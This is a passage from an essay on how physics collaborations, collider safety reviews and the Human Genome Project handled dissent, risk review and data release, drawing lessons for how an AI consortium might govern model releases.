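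CERN then sent neutrinos in much shorter bursts, and they still arrived about 62 nanoseconds early, which ruled out one possible error. Ereditato said that all the members had signed the new version of the paper, according to The New York Times' *Neutrino Finding Is Repeated in Second Experiment, Opera Scientists Say*. But the repeat used the same timing system as the original, so it had the same faults. If Ereditato was right about the signatures, members stopped dissenting openly while the result was still wrong.

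On 22 February 2012 OPERA admitted that it had found two possible faults. Reich explains in *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down* that a bad connection in an optical fibre had delayed a timing signal by 73 nanoseconds, making the neutrinos seem early. A clock that ran slightly fast had partly hidden the effect, and together the two faults accounted for the 60-nanosecond early arrival. In March ICARUS, another experiment in the same laboratory, found that neutrinos did not exceed the speed of light. According to CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, four experiments there, including OPERA, agreed on this by June.

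OPERA's group leaders held a vote of no confidence in Ereditato and the physics coordinator, Dario Autiero, on 29 March 2012. *Leaders of faster-than-light experiment step down* (2012), citing an unnamed member, reports 16 votes against the two men, 13 for them and several abstentions. Luca Stanco, leader of the Padua group, gave Commissariat a matching figure of 55% against them (*Spokesperson for the OPERA collaboration resigns*). The rules required a two-thirds vote to remove them, but both resigned within a day or so. Stanco's main complaint was that Ereditato had not made it clear enough that the result was preliminary. Ereditato maintained that it was right to release an uncomfortable result for others to examine.

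CDF, an experiment at the Tevatron collider near Chicago, had a larger revolt in October 2008, when roughly a third of its 600 or so members left their names off a paper. The paper reported a surplus of collisions in which muons, particles like electrons but heavier, seemed to appear too far from where the beams met. It did not claim a new particle, only that CDF could not explain the events. D0, the rival experiment at the Tevatron, looked for the same surplus in 2009 and found nothing significant.

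Physicists generally treat the right to remove one's name as a way to let a paper go ahead without forcing anyone to endorse it. The ALICE Collaboration gives this right to every author and does not let a team leader remove an author without that person's agreement. Junk and Lyons, who describe CDF's usual procedure, say that a large number of missing names sends readers a strong signal. But a reader of the CDF paper would have had to compare its author list with an earlier one to notice the missing names, and would still not have learned what the objections were. In OPERA's case, the public learned the reasons within two weeks, but only because some of the dissenters spoke to journalists.

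Letting members withdraw their names would be too weak a safeguard for a decision to release a model. A scientist who refuses to sign a paper protects their own reputation, and the worst likely result of publishing it is that other physicists waste some time on a false lead. If an engineer took their name off a dangerous model, everyone else would face the same danger as before. An AI consortium could still let people withdraw their names, as long as their reasons went into the public record of the decision.

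OPERA and CDF both published results while admitting doubts about them. This worked reasonably well for CDF, whose readers were mostly other physicists. It failed for OPERA because newspapers around the world carried the story, and the doubts got much less attention than the claim. A consortium could likewise release a model with a list of its known weaknesses. This would help careful users but would not stop anyone who wanted to misuse the model. A better way to act on doubt would be to release the model first to a small group, under conditions the consortium could still tighten.

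### A leak and a long delay

Members who disagree with a collaboration's procedure can also go around it. On 21 April 2011, someone anonymously posted the summary of an ATLAS internal note as a comment on a physics blog. In the note, a few members claimed to have found a signal that might be the Higgs boson, at a rate about 30 times higher than theory predicted. ATLAS replied that it had not reviewed or approved the work. In May it published a reviewed analysis that found no such signal, and physicists discovered the Higgs boson the following year with a different mass.

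The leak supports the case for review, since the claim was wrong and the ordinary procedure dealt with it in weeks. It also shows how hard it is to keep a secret among some 3,000 people. Nobody has established why the leaker did it, so there is little basis for calling it whistleblowing. An AI consortium would need to keep unfinished test results confidential, because they can be misleading or dangerous. That rule would otherwise suppress warnings too, so staff who believed that managers were ignoring a serious risk would need somebody outside the project whom they were allowed to tell.

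The longest of these disputes was over how papers from the LHC experiments should list Russian institutes after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Some members objected to appearing next to these institutes, some of whose leaders had publicly supported the war. Others thought it wrong to punish colleagues for what their government had done. With no agreement, the collaborations kept posting results online under the collaboration's name, without the usual list of authors, but held back the final versions from journals. By the end of the year, well over a hundred papers were awaiting journal publication.

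In early 2023, the LHC collaborations compromised on how to list scientists at Russian and Belarusian institutes. They would name the scientists but describe each institute only as one that had a cooperation agreement with CERN. The governments on CERN's Council were left to decide whether to continue the cooperation itself. They let the agreements lapse, and CERN's cooperation with Russia ended on 30 November 2024.

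The collaborations stopped publishing in journals without ever voting to do so, because they could not agree on an alternative to the old author list. In practice, this gave the people who objected to the old list a veto that no constitution granted. Other physicists could still read the results, but the halt hurt mainly younger members, who need published papers with their names on them when they apply for jobs.

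Delay can act as a hidden veto when a decision needs widespread agreement and has no deadline. ALICE has some protection against this in ordinary cases. Its editorial board decides what to do about overdue papers, and if a reviewer of a conference talk does not respond after a reminder, the conference committee can generally decide without them. These rules help when people are slow or busy, but they would not have helped in 2022, when the members had all the information they needed and disagreed about what was right.

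A hidden veto on an AI release is safer than a hidden approval, but it would be better if partners had to block releases openly, with written reasons and a date for the others to reconsider. Otherwise a partner could delay a safe model for commercial reasons while claiming safety concerns, and the others would gradually stop believing such claims.

### Is heavy review worth the cost?

Junk and Lyons say that the later rounds of internal review can take several months or even years, often to remove tiny flaws. They also say that a collaboration can review an important result much faster without being less thorough, if enough people drop their other work. That is plausible, and LIGO took only five months to publish its first detection. But the more important a result is, the more leaders want to announce it first, as happened at OPERA.

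Conformity is harder to deal with than slowness. Junk and Lyons warn that a collaboration may repeat the same arguments to itself until nobody questions them. They also cite Klein and Roodman, who plotted measurements of the same quantities over several decades and found that new values tended to stay suspiciously close to earlier ones. Physicists may have looked harder for mistakes when their answer disagreed with the accepted one. Some of the pattern has a more innocent explanation, because experiments often share sources of error. Still, reviewers who question surprising results more than expected ones will push everybody towards the accepted answer.

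In AI, the expected answer will often be that the model is safe enough, particularly if the last few models were. Reviewers should therefore examine a reassuring test as sceptically as an alarming one. It would also help to have at least one reviewer who hasn't been exposed to the group's habits of thought. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents analyse physics data and other agents review the work, as members of a collaboration would. One of these reviewers sees only the original question and the finished work, without the project's methods and conventions or any earlier reviews, so that it judges the physics alone. A consortium could do the same with outside human experts.

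Defenders of heavy review can point to its record. Junk and Lyons conclude that particle physicists publish reliable results nearly all of the time, and CMS has said its internal scrutiny is so strict that no journal would reject its papers. Both judgements come from insiders, and neither includes a comparison with a lighter system. The failures described here are better evidence, because they mostly involved people who announced a result before finishing the available checks or who lacked information that no internal referee could have supplied. There are few well-known cases of a collaboration losing a major discovery because its reviewers were too strict, although such cases would be harder to find.

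Physicists can also take longer to decide. Junk and Lyons point out that a fact about particles stays true if its discovery comes a year late, whereas a delay in a drug trial can lead to deaths. AI is closer to medicine in this respect, because people who could have benefited from a useful model lose something while the partners argue. The length of the review should depend on whether the partners could undo a mistake. If they run the model on their own computers, they can begin with a short review and a few users, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. If they intend to publish the weights, they won't be able to withdraw them afterward, so several more months of argument would be worthwhile.

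## Who judged whether a collider could destroy the Earth, and was that judgement credible?

Two laboratories have had to convince the public that a new collider would not destroy the Earth. If they were wrong, nobody could correct the error afterwards. Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, faced this before it started the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashed gold nuclei together, in 2000, and CERN faced it before switching on the LHC in 2008. Both laboratories chose most of the people who reviewed the danger, and the reviewers found none. They were almost certainly right, but that does not tell us whether outsiders had good reason to trust them at the time.

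### What people feared, and the main argument against it

People worried that a collider could destroy the Earth in three ways. First, it could create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter rich in strange quarks, which are heavier relatives of the quarks in ordinary atoms. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract ordinary nuclei and turn them into more strange matter until it had converted the whole planet. Second, it could create a microscopic black hole that, if it did not evaporate, could settle inside the Earth and slowly consume it. Third, it could trigger vacuum decay, in which a violent collision would shift empty space into a more stable state, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody has observed any of these, but physicists had discussed all three in serious journals.

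The main argument for safety is that the Earth, the Moon and the stars have survived billions of years of similar collisions with cosmic rays, which are particles from space. Some cosmic rays have far more energy than a collider can supply. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, estimated that cosmic-ray collisions on the Earth alone had been equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes.

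This argument has a gap. A cosmic ray strikes a stationary target, so whatever the collision creates keeps moving very fast. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, and the products may end up almost at rest. A stable black hole with no electric charge could fly straight through the Earth if a cosmic ray made it, but might stay if the LHC made it. The reviewers therefore had to find places in nature where such an object would have stopped, or show by other means that it could not exist.

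### Brookhaven appoints a panel

The public argument began almost by accident, with a letter in the July 1999 *Scientific American*, as the law professor Eric Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). The letter came from a reader, Walter Wagner, who worried that RHIC might create black holes. It ran with a reply from the physicist Frank Wilczek, who later won a Nobel Prize. Wilczek dismissed black holes but mentioned strangelets as a more respectable speculation. He called a disaster "not plausible", but journalists focused on the strangelets.

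Before the end of the month, Brookhaven's director had asked the physicists Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of MIT, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek for a report. None of the four was on Brookhaven's staff, but Busza led one of the experiments that would use the collider, and Wilczek had already given his opinion in print. They finished the report in about two months.

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues focused mainly on strangelets, which are small lumps of strange matter. They argued that a disaster required four conditions to hold at once, and they thought each was unlikely. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, strangelets would have to last long enough to matter, a collision of heavy nuclei would have to be able to make one, and that strangelet would have to be negatively charged. They also pointed out that the Moon, which has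 no atmosphere to shield it, has survived about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei in cosmic rays and iron on its surface. This argument assumed, among other things, that a fast-moving strangelet would survive being slowed down by lunar rock. They acknowledged that sufficiently pessimistic assumptions could defeat the argument, and said their case rested mainly on theory.

The panel saw no reason to delay RHIC. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that, apart from the physics, a delay could have helped a competitor, CERN. Three theorists at CERN, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, published their own analysis at about the same time and also found RHIC safe. They worked for a different laboratory, but it was planning similar collisions in its ALICE experiment, so it too had an interest in the answer.

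### CERN reviews the LHC

Wilczek had assumed that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. By 2001 theorists had shown that the LHC might make them if space has extra dimensions, because gravity could then be strong enough at very short distances. CERN responded with a series of reviews.

| Review | Who started it | Who did it | Main argument about black holes |
|---|---|---|---|
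| LHC Safety Study Group, 2003 | CERN's Director-General | Six physicists, one of them at CERN | They would evaporate at once |
| Giddings and Mangano, 2008 | The two authors | One physicist at CERN, one at the University of California | Dense stars have survived, or growth would take billions of years |
| LHC Safety Assessment Group, 2008 | CERN's management | Five physicists, at least four of them at CERN | Evaporation, backed by Giddings and Mangano's work |
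| Scientific Policy Committee, 2008 | A standing committee that advises the CERN Council | Five physicists | Endorsed the two 2008 studies |

The 2003 group relied on Stephen Hawking's prediction that black holes give off radiation and shrink, the smallest ones fastest. Nobody has observed this radiation. In 2004 William Unruh, who had helped establish the theory, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that it was still an open question whether real black holes emit it. Unruh later said that critics of the LHC had missed his point, and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate. Even so, CERN could no longer comfortably base its safety case on evaporation alone.

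Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore asked what would happen if the black holes did not evaporate. They calculated that in a universe with seven or more dimensions, a black hole would need billions of years to threaten the Earth. With five dimensions it might need as little as 300,000 years, which they did not consider reassuring. For those cases they turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, remains of dead stars that are dense enough to stop a black hole that would pass through the Earth. Neutron stars helped less than they had hoped, because strong magnetic fields slow the incoming cosmic rays. They found eight known white dwarfs with the right mass, age and magnetic field. If cosmic rays could make dangerous black holes, those stars should have vanished long ago. Johnson notes that the only observations Giddings and Mangano cited for five of the eight came from a single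 paper.

Ellis and colleagues still gave evaporation as their first reason and used the evidence from stars as a backup, so Johnson goes too far in describing CERN as having abandoned the evaporation argument. The Ellis paper also had better evidence on strangelets than the RHIC panel, because RHIC had by then been running for several years. RHIC's measurements fitted a simple model in which a strangelet is about as likely to form in a collision as an ice cube in a furnace. The LHC would have been harder to defend on this point if RHIC had not run first. Similarly, when developers train a series of increasingly large AI models, each model can provide evidence about the next, as long as the steps are small enough for the comparison to hold.

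The organisation of the review was weaker than its physics. Mangano belonged to the Safety Assessment Group, so he helped assess the danger using a paper he had co-written with Giddings. Giddings did not work for CERN, but in 2006 it had approved his application for a visiting post, which he held in 2009. They gave the group their paper before anyone outside could see it. The Scientific Policy Committee received both studies in May 2008. The public got them after the committee had approved them, only a few months before the collider was due to start.

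The conclusions also became more certain as they moved up the organisation. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The Safety Assessment Group, summarising their work, wrote of "no conceivable danger". The Scientific Policy Committee then said that the evidence excluded any possibility of danger. It cited the survival of the Sun, although Giddings and Mangano had turned to much denser stars because bodies like the Sun might not stop a black hole. No new evidence justified the stronger wording. Something similar could easily happen in an AI project, where technical staff write a careful test report, managers summarise it, and the partners' representatives vote after reading only the summary. The technical staff who wrote the report should have to approve each summary before anyone relies on it.

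Rainer Plaga, an outside astrophysicist working as a German civil servant, read the physics closely and argued in August 2008 that Giddings and Mangano had not excluded all risk. Within 19 days they answered one of his two arguments, saying that he had applied a formula inconsistently. They did not address the other, which concerned black holes smaller than they had assumed. Plaga had also suggested raising the LHC's energy in steps. CERN later planned its first long run at half the design energy, so a gentler start had evidently been possible, but it did this only because a faulty electrical connection had wrecked part of the machine in September 2008.

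### How small a risk is small enough?

The RHIC panel ran into difficulty when it tried to quantify the danger. Under its most cautious assumptions, the Moon's survival implied only that the chance of disaster over RHIC's ten-year life was below about 1 in 10,000. The panel called this "a comfortable margin of error". The figure is an upper limit, so the true risk could have been zero, and the panel thought theory ruled out a disaster anyway. But few people would be reassured to hear that an experiment has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth.

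In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent explained what was wrong with such reassurances. He multiplied each limit on the risk by the world's population, then six billion. The CERN theorists had put the risk over ten years below 1 in 50 million, which allows for up to 120 expected deaths. Kent doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The theorists had also said that their result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but a yearly risk of 1 in 500 million, repeated for that long, would make the end of the world more likely than not.

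After Kent objected, the panel withdrew the phrase about a comfortable margin, refined its most cautious limit to about 1 in 100,000, and added that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent considered this an adequate scientific response but a poor public one. He understood that the US government had allowed RHIC to go ahead partly because of the original version, and Brookhaven's website still referred readers to that version in April 2003.

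Kent proposed a much stricter standard, based on British rules for nuclear waste. Those rules rejected a yearly risk above about one in a million of an accident that would typically kill around five people. Applied to the world's population, the same standard gives a yearly limit of about 1 in 10¹⁵, and counting future generations makes it stricter still. De Rújula thought it absurd to multiply the probability by that population. Others preferred to accept an experiment if it was less dangerous than natural hazards such as a large asteroid strike. Kent replied that an unavoidable natural risk does not justify imposing an extra one on people who have not agreed to it. He conceded that his standard left out the benefits of the research, which might justify accepting some risk. But nobody had made that case for RHIC, since its defenders had said there was no risk worth discussing.

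Richard Posner, an American appeals judge, did try to weigh benefits against risk. In a 2004 book he valued human extinction at $600 trillion, put RHIC's benefits at $250 million a year and assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster each year. After discounting future sums, he calculated a net loss to society of $100 million. Johnson raised the benefits to $350 million a year, cut Posner's value for each life from $50,000 to $35,000, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion. Such a calculation is too fragile to settle whether to run a collider, but making one at least requires people to state their assumptions, which neither laboratory's reviewers had to do.

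### The chance that the experts are wrong

Even a very small stated risk assumes that the argument behind it is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what happens when one drops that assumption. They called the disaster X and the event that the safety argument is sound A. The total probability of disaster is then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

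The total risk is the sum of two parts. The first is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. Suppose experts calculate a risk of 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The first part is then just under 1 in a billion and the second is 1 in a million. The total is about 1 in a million, a thousand times what the experts reported, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake.

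Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The argument in the CERN theorists' paper on RHIC has about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give it a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

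RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that its reviewers had missed a flaw in the argument for its safety. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if such disasters were common, anyone able to ask about the risk would live on a planet that had escaped them. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and found that the risk was still tiny, less than 1 in a trillion per year.

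The formula's weak point is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, because nobody knows how to estimate it. The table varies only this number and keeps the other two from the example.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion |

A physicist could reasonably say that a mistake in a calculation about white dwarfs doesn't make stable black holes any more likely to exist, so the last row is closer to the truth than the first. Ord and colleagues would answer that this claim needs its own argument, which could also be wrong. They suggested 1,000 expected deaths as an illustrative limit for the LHC. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%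 to meet that limit. They claimed only that nobody had shown the chance to be that low.

They also considered the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, including dropping a pencil. They replied that nobody can describe how dropping a pencil might end the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The doubt can also be reduced by adding an independent argument, which makes it less likely that the whole case is wrong. They praised Giddings and Mangano for building their case this way. Giddings and Mangano argued that if black holes did not evaporate, they would keep an electric charge and get stuck in ordinary stars and planets, so the survival of those bodies would be evidence of safety. If that argument also failed, the survival of white dwarfs would still be evidence.

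By this reasoning, very small probabilities are close to useless on their own. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once put the probability of a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support that figure, so the chance that the argument is wrong would make up practically all of the remaining risk. The same problem affects a safety case for an AI model, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a stated use. If testers put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that their tests missed something the model can do, the partners should spend their time on the second number.

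### Why the courts did not decide

Opponents of the LHC sued in several countries. In Hawaii, Wagner and Luis Sancho relied on a US law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case in 2008 because the US government's role in the LHC was too small for the law to apply. She wrote that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists", but thought it belonged in politics. Even if the plaintiffs had won, the government would only have had to write an environmental report.

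A Swiss court dismissed another case because CERN is immune under its treaty with Switzerland. In Germany, a plaintiff tried to get around this immunity by suing the German government, seeking to force it to use its CERN membership to stop the LHC from running at full power. The lower courts refused. The Constitutional Court declined to take up the complaint in 2010, saying the plaintiff had not coherently explained how the experiments would cause the disaster. Even a victory might have changed little, since Germany had one of 20 votes on the CERN Council. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg rejected a request for an emergency halt in August 2008, in a short email that gave no reasons.

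None of these courts heard evidence on whether the LHC was safe. Johnson argued that a court would have struggled to assess such evidence. An American judge can order a temporary halt if the plaintiff raises serious questions and would suffer much more from a refusal than the defendant would from a halt. A risk of destroying the Earth easily meets the second condition, but a judge cannot tell whether the questions are serious without understanding the physics, and the hearing may take place within ten days. Expert witnesses would not settle the matter, because most people who understood the physics depended on the field for their careers. Relying on the majority view among physicists would be circular, since the plaintiffs' complaint was that physicists as a group had misjudged the risk.

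Johnson proposed that judges examine the people and the process. They could ask how new the theory was, how often earlier assurances had failed, how complicated the argument was and what would happen to the career of anyone who disagreed. Courts have experience with such questions, and one precedent suggests that they can act on a small risk. In 1946 an American appeals court stopped a company from mining coal beneath a railway. A landslide was unlikely to hit a train, but the court would not "gamble with human life, at whatever odds". However, almost any experiment at the frontier of a science involves new theory and experts with careers at stake, so the answers to Johnson's questions could count against harmless work too. Johnson took no position on whether a court should stop the LHC.

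### Did the process deserve trust?

The reviews did badly on independence, although better judges would have been hard to find. Only particle physicists could follow the details, and most of them wanted the machines to run. Posner had warned that career concerns can sway scientists' judgement when the science is uncertain. The physicist Francesco Calogero, who discussed RHIC privately with colleagues, wrote in 2000 that most of them seemed more concerned with public relations than with complete objectivity. The Scientific Policy Committee was the most independent of CERN's reviewers, since it answered to the Council and not to management, but its members came from the same field. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent suggested giving one team the job of arguing for safety and another the job of finding flaws. Both teams could have included people with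 a stake in the outcome, as long as the second team's task was to disagree. In practice, Kent and Plaga looked for flaws without being asked, and the laboratories were free to ignore them.

Neither laboratory said in advance what level of risk would make it stop. Physicists had discussed such a threshold before. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have called off the first test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculations, later suggested that Compton had made the number up. Still, people can question even an invented threshold before the experiment, but RHIC's panel calculated upper limits on the risk before calling them comfortable.

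The reviewers could also only advise the laboratories that had commissioned them, and no court would order a halt when outsiders sought one. The reviewers' lack of authority may have mattered less than it appears, because a critical report would have been very hard to ignore. But it meant that only the people who had spent years and billions preparing for the start could have prevented it.

Both laboratories did much better on publication, releasing full technical arguments that anyone with the training could check. Kent's corrections show that this checking worked. The laboratories did not publish any internal disagreement. Calogero thanked several colleagues for their help without naming them, so that nobody would associate them with his views, and Johnson took this as a possible sign that doubters feared for their reputations. The atmosphere at CERN cannot have encouraged doubters to speak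 up. In August 2008 John Ellis, a member of the Safety Assessment Group, gave a talk to colleagues in which he called the critics "nuts" and said that the way to end the argument was to get the LHC working.

Running the colliders has not answered every question, because by Giddings and Mangano's figures a slow-growing black hole could go unnoticed for hundreds of thousands of years. The best reason to believe the colliders are safe is still the one the reviewers gave, that nature has made the same collisions many times. That evidence did not depend on anyone's honesty or independence, so it partly made up for the laboratories reviewing themselves. A new AI model has no comparable natural record, so outsiders would have to rely much more on the people who judged its safety.

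## How did the Human Genome Project settle what to release, and when?

The Human Genome Project's leaders decided in advance that its centres would put almost everything they produced online at once, without waiting for a paper. Reviewing each result before publication, as physics collaborations do, would have been difficult because the centres produced new DNA sequence every day and other biologists wanted to use it immediately.

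Many geneticists had reasons to dislike such a rule. In the early 1990s they were racing to find the genes behind diseases such as cystic fibrosis. Finding one could take ten years, and a centre that shared its data early might help a rival find the gene first. Patents were also at stake. In 1991 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) itself applied for patents on hundreds of gene fragments whose function nobody knew, and it dropped the applications only in 1994. The project's first release policy therefore gave centres six months to check their data and gain "some scientific advantage" from it (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018, *The Bermuda Triangle*).

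Waiting six months to release data was too slow once large-scale sequencing began, because two centres could spend that time sequencing the same region. John Sulston in Britain and Robert Waterston in the United States had seen a faster system work when they led the sequencing of a nematode worm. Laboratories in that field shared unfinished data to catch errors and avoid duplication.

### What the centres agreed in Bermuda

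In February 1996 the Wellcome Trust brought about 50 scientists and officials to Bermuda, where Sulston and Waterston proposed daily release. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data* reproduces the summaries of that meeting and a second one in 1997. Neither summary contains a 24-hour deadline or a patent clause, although people often describe the result as a promise to publish everything within 24 hours and patent nothing. NHGRI, the NIH's genome institute, set out the deadline and the patent policy for its own grantees. NHGRI (1996) dealt with patents, and NHGRI (2003) dates the 24-hour rule to April 1997.

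| Document | Main rules |
|---|---|
| Bermuda summary, February 1996 | All human sequence from large publicly funded centres goes into the public domain. Centres release assemblies as soon as possible, some of them daily, and send finished sequence to public databases immediately. |
| NHGRI policy, April 1996 | Rapid release is a condition of the grant. Raw sequence is unsuitable for patents. |
| Bermuda summary, early 1997 | Most sequence should have at most one error per 10,000 letters. A centre can reserve a region for a year at most. |
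| NHGRI policy, April 1997 | Grantees release assemblies of 2,000 letters or more within 24 hours. |

(An assembly is a stretch of sequence that a computer has pieced together from shorter overlapping fragments.)

NHGRI could not simply ban patents, because the US Bayh-Dole Act lets grantees patent inventions made with federal money. It told grantees that raw sequence without a known function had no specific use and so did not merit a patent. It also said it would monitor their patent filings and might seek a legal exception for future grants. Grantees seem to have complied. Rapid release also helped, since a sequence is hard to patent as new once it is on a public website.

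The official summary records that all participants endorsed the principles. Maxson Jones and colleagues found that the agreement was less certain. The participants voted by a show of hands, as individuals, because most had no authority to commit their funders. Francis Collins, who ran the American genome institute, wrote "endorsed unanimously" in one part of his notes and "I think we agreed" in another. Maynard Olson, a leading gene mapper who boycotted the meeting, later doubted that even a majority had been in favour.

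Olson supported open data but thought a day was too short to check whether a machine had run properly. Craig Venter, who then ran a large sequencing laboratory, also objected to imposing nightly release on everyone. Sulston's answer was to keep unfinished sequence separate from finished sequence and label it unreliable, so that biologists could use it at their own risk. This was reasonable for DNA data but would be a poor approach for a half-tested AI model, because the people the model harms may never have seen the label.

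### How two funders brought the others into line

The Wellcome Trust and the NIH paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing, and both made rapid release a condition of their grants. They could not use grants to impose this condition on centres in Germany, Japan and France. But they could have finished the genome without those centres, which badly wanted to take part.

Germany had the most serious conflict. Its scientists could keep new data confidential for up to six months, and its research ministry had promised a group of eight drug and chemical companies privileged access for the next three. In return, the companies paid for an agency to handle patents and licences. German officials also worried about patent law, because American inventors could apply for a patent up to a year after publishing, while in Europe publication could destroy the claim.

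In March 1997 Collins and Aristides Patrinos, who headed the Department of Energy's side of the project, wrote to the ministry that a country with such restrictions was by definition not participating in the Human Genome Project. André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing, threatened to turn down a grant of nearly 20 million marks unless he could publish at once. The ministry invited the leading British and American figures to a meeting in Bonn, but none of them came. By early 1998 it had exempted the sequencing centres from its policy. Years later, the ministry said it could not trace any patents to the privileged access.

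Japan received a similar letter in 1998 and let its main sequencing group follow the Bermuda rules under an unwritten understanding. The French national centre followed them for its own projects without a formal policy. China joined in 1999 on condition that its funders accepted daily release.

So pressure from two funders did much to produce the consensus, and the same pressure could have produced a bad rule instead of a good one. Two partners that supplied 90% of an AI consortium's computing could probably dictate its release policy, whatever formal voting rights the others had.

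The centres also put pressure on each other. At each Bermuda meeting they compared what they had promised to sequence with what they had released. From 1997 a centre could reserve only about three times as much of the genome as it had released the year before, so a centre that hoarded data or promised too much lost its claim to future work. Even so, some centres still released data only quarterly in 1997. The participants agreed to test quality by exchanging raw data and giving the same set to two centres, hoping the two would compete to find errors.

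### The race with Celera

In May 1998 Venter and the company that made the leading sequencing machines announced a new firm, soon named Celera Genomics. It planned to sequence the human genome faster and more cheaply than the public project by skipping the slow mapping stage and using computers to fit the fragments together. Venter proposed to release data every three months, sell subscriptions to a fuller database and patent a limited number of genes. Meanwhile, Celera could download all the data the public project produced.

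The public project sped up. Within days the Wellcome Trust raised the Sanger Centre's target from one-sixth of the genome to one-third, according to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*. In 1999 the project concentrated its sequencing in five large centres, four American and one British, whose leaders often held weekly telephone calls. They moved the completion date from 2005 to 2003 and aimed to produce a rough draft first. Competition made the project more efficient but left decisions to fewer people. An AI consortium trying to catch up with a private company would face the same pressure to favour the partners with the most computers.

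Celera also threatened the project's political support. At a congressional hearing in June 1998, Collins had to explain why taxpayers should pay for something a company had offered to do, and he made daily release a large part of his case. In *The Common Thread* (2002), Sulston recalled fearing that Congress might have overridden the NIH if the project had been purely American. American politicians had no authority over the Wellcome Trust, so its money gave the project some protection. This is a strong argument for having at least two independent funders, preferably in different countries.

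The two sides tried to combine their efforts. At a meeting near Washington on 29 December 1999, the public negotiators offered Celera exclusive commercial rights to the merged data for six to 12 months. The company wanted five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rush to Crack Genetic Code Breeds Trouble*, or up to four, according to the Sanger Institute's *Genome talks collapse over commercial ownership* (2000). It also wanted rights over later improvements by public researchers and over products such as DNA chips, which test thousands of genes at once. In March 2000 the Wellcome Trust released the public side's letter of rejection, and the head of Celera's parent company called the release "slimy".

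The offer is more revealing than the breakdown. Less than three years after threatening Germany over three months of privileged access, the project's leaders were prepared to give a competitor up to a year. They had reason to, since a merger might have produced a better genome sooner. But a release rule that the partners can bargain away under pressure gives outsiders less assurance than it seems to.

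Patrinos eventually arranged a truce. On 26 June 2000, Collins and Venter stood beside President Clinton at the White House as he and Tony Blair, who joined from London, announced the completion of a first survey of the genome. Neither the public project nor Celera had a finished sequence. The public project published in *Nature* and Celera in *Science*, a day apart, in February 2001.

*Science* normally required authors to put their sequences in a public database, but it let Celera keep its data on its own website. Smaglik (2000) reported that publicly funded scientists could download up to a million letters of sequence without signing an agreement. Company scientists had to promise not to commercialise their results or pass on the data. Ewan Birney, who worked on one of the public databases, said the arrangement was tolerable for people studying single genes but bad for those analysing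 the whole genome. Harold Varmus, a former NIH director, worried that other authors would ask for the same treatment. Russo reported in *Data-Sharing Forum Attracts a Crowd* that *Science*'s editor later called the deal "an aberration" but did not rule out another. In April 2002 the journal published a genome from the company Syngenta, again with restrictions.

*Science* took a useful precaution by keeping a copy of Celera's database and saying it would release the copy if the company clearly tightened its terms. An AI consortium could similarly give an outside trustee a sealed copy of its safety tests, with instructions to publish them if the partners broke a promise to do so.

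Some evidence suggests that open release served science better. Maxson Jones and colleagues cite a 2013 study by the economist Heidi Williams, who compared genes that the public project sequenced first with genes whose data Celera restricted for a time. Scientific citations were 20 to 30% higher for the openly released genes, and the gain in diagnostic tests was similar, so open access evidently helped companies as well as academics. But wider use of a powerful AI model would include more misuse, so the result doesn't transfer directly to publishing weights.

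### Credit for those who share first

Early release meant that sequencing centres could do the expensive work and somebody else could publish the first analysis. In December 2000 NHGRI let centres attach a condition to some of their raw data. Anyone could use those data for any purpose except publishing a large-scale analysis of the whole genome before the centre did. By early 2002 scientists were arguing over whether such limits were acceptable.

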